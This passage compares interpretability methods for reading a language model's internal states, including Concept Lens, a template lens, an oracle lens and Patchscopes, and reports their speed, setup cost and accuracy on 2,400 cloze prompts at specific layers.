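| Concept Lens | J-lens or R-lens, fixed prompts and search limits | At most 0.1 hours for 52 layers | Can propose plausible phrases from the text, then scores them against the state | Exchanges tested on 2,400 prompts |

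If an auditor already knows which words matter, the template lens is a sensible choice. Once the vectors exist, it reads 52 layers in about half a second, compared with about 4.4 seconds for Concept Lens. For an open search, Concept Lens requires far less setup than the oracle lens, but its candidates depend heavily on the text. On three models, the top entry from the fast version of Concept Lens matched that of a slower version in only 91 to 95 percent of readouts, because rounding differences can change which candidates are kept.

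Patchscopes is useful for getting a quick first description. It gives no vector for a concept, but the model can reason further from the states it inserts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on questions that require two factual steps. The model answered 50 percent correctly with Patchscopes, 20 percent in ordinary use, and 36 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. This shows that the model can use the inserted information in a new run, but not that it used that information in the original run.

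Little direct evidence shows whether the oracle lens or Concept Lens reads states more accurately. The Tsinghua team compared them on the 2,400 clozes at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the only layer for which a public oracle lens exists. The intended concept appeared in 2.17 percent of the oracle lens's readouts, compared with 1.08 percent for Concept Lens with the J-lens and 2.79 percent with the R-lens. The first tokens of these concepts become readable mainly in layers 50 to 60, so a fair comparison would need an oracle lens trained for one of those layers.
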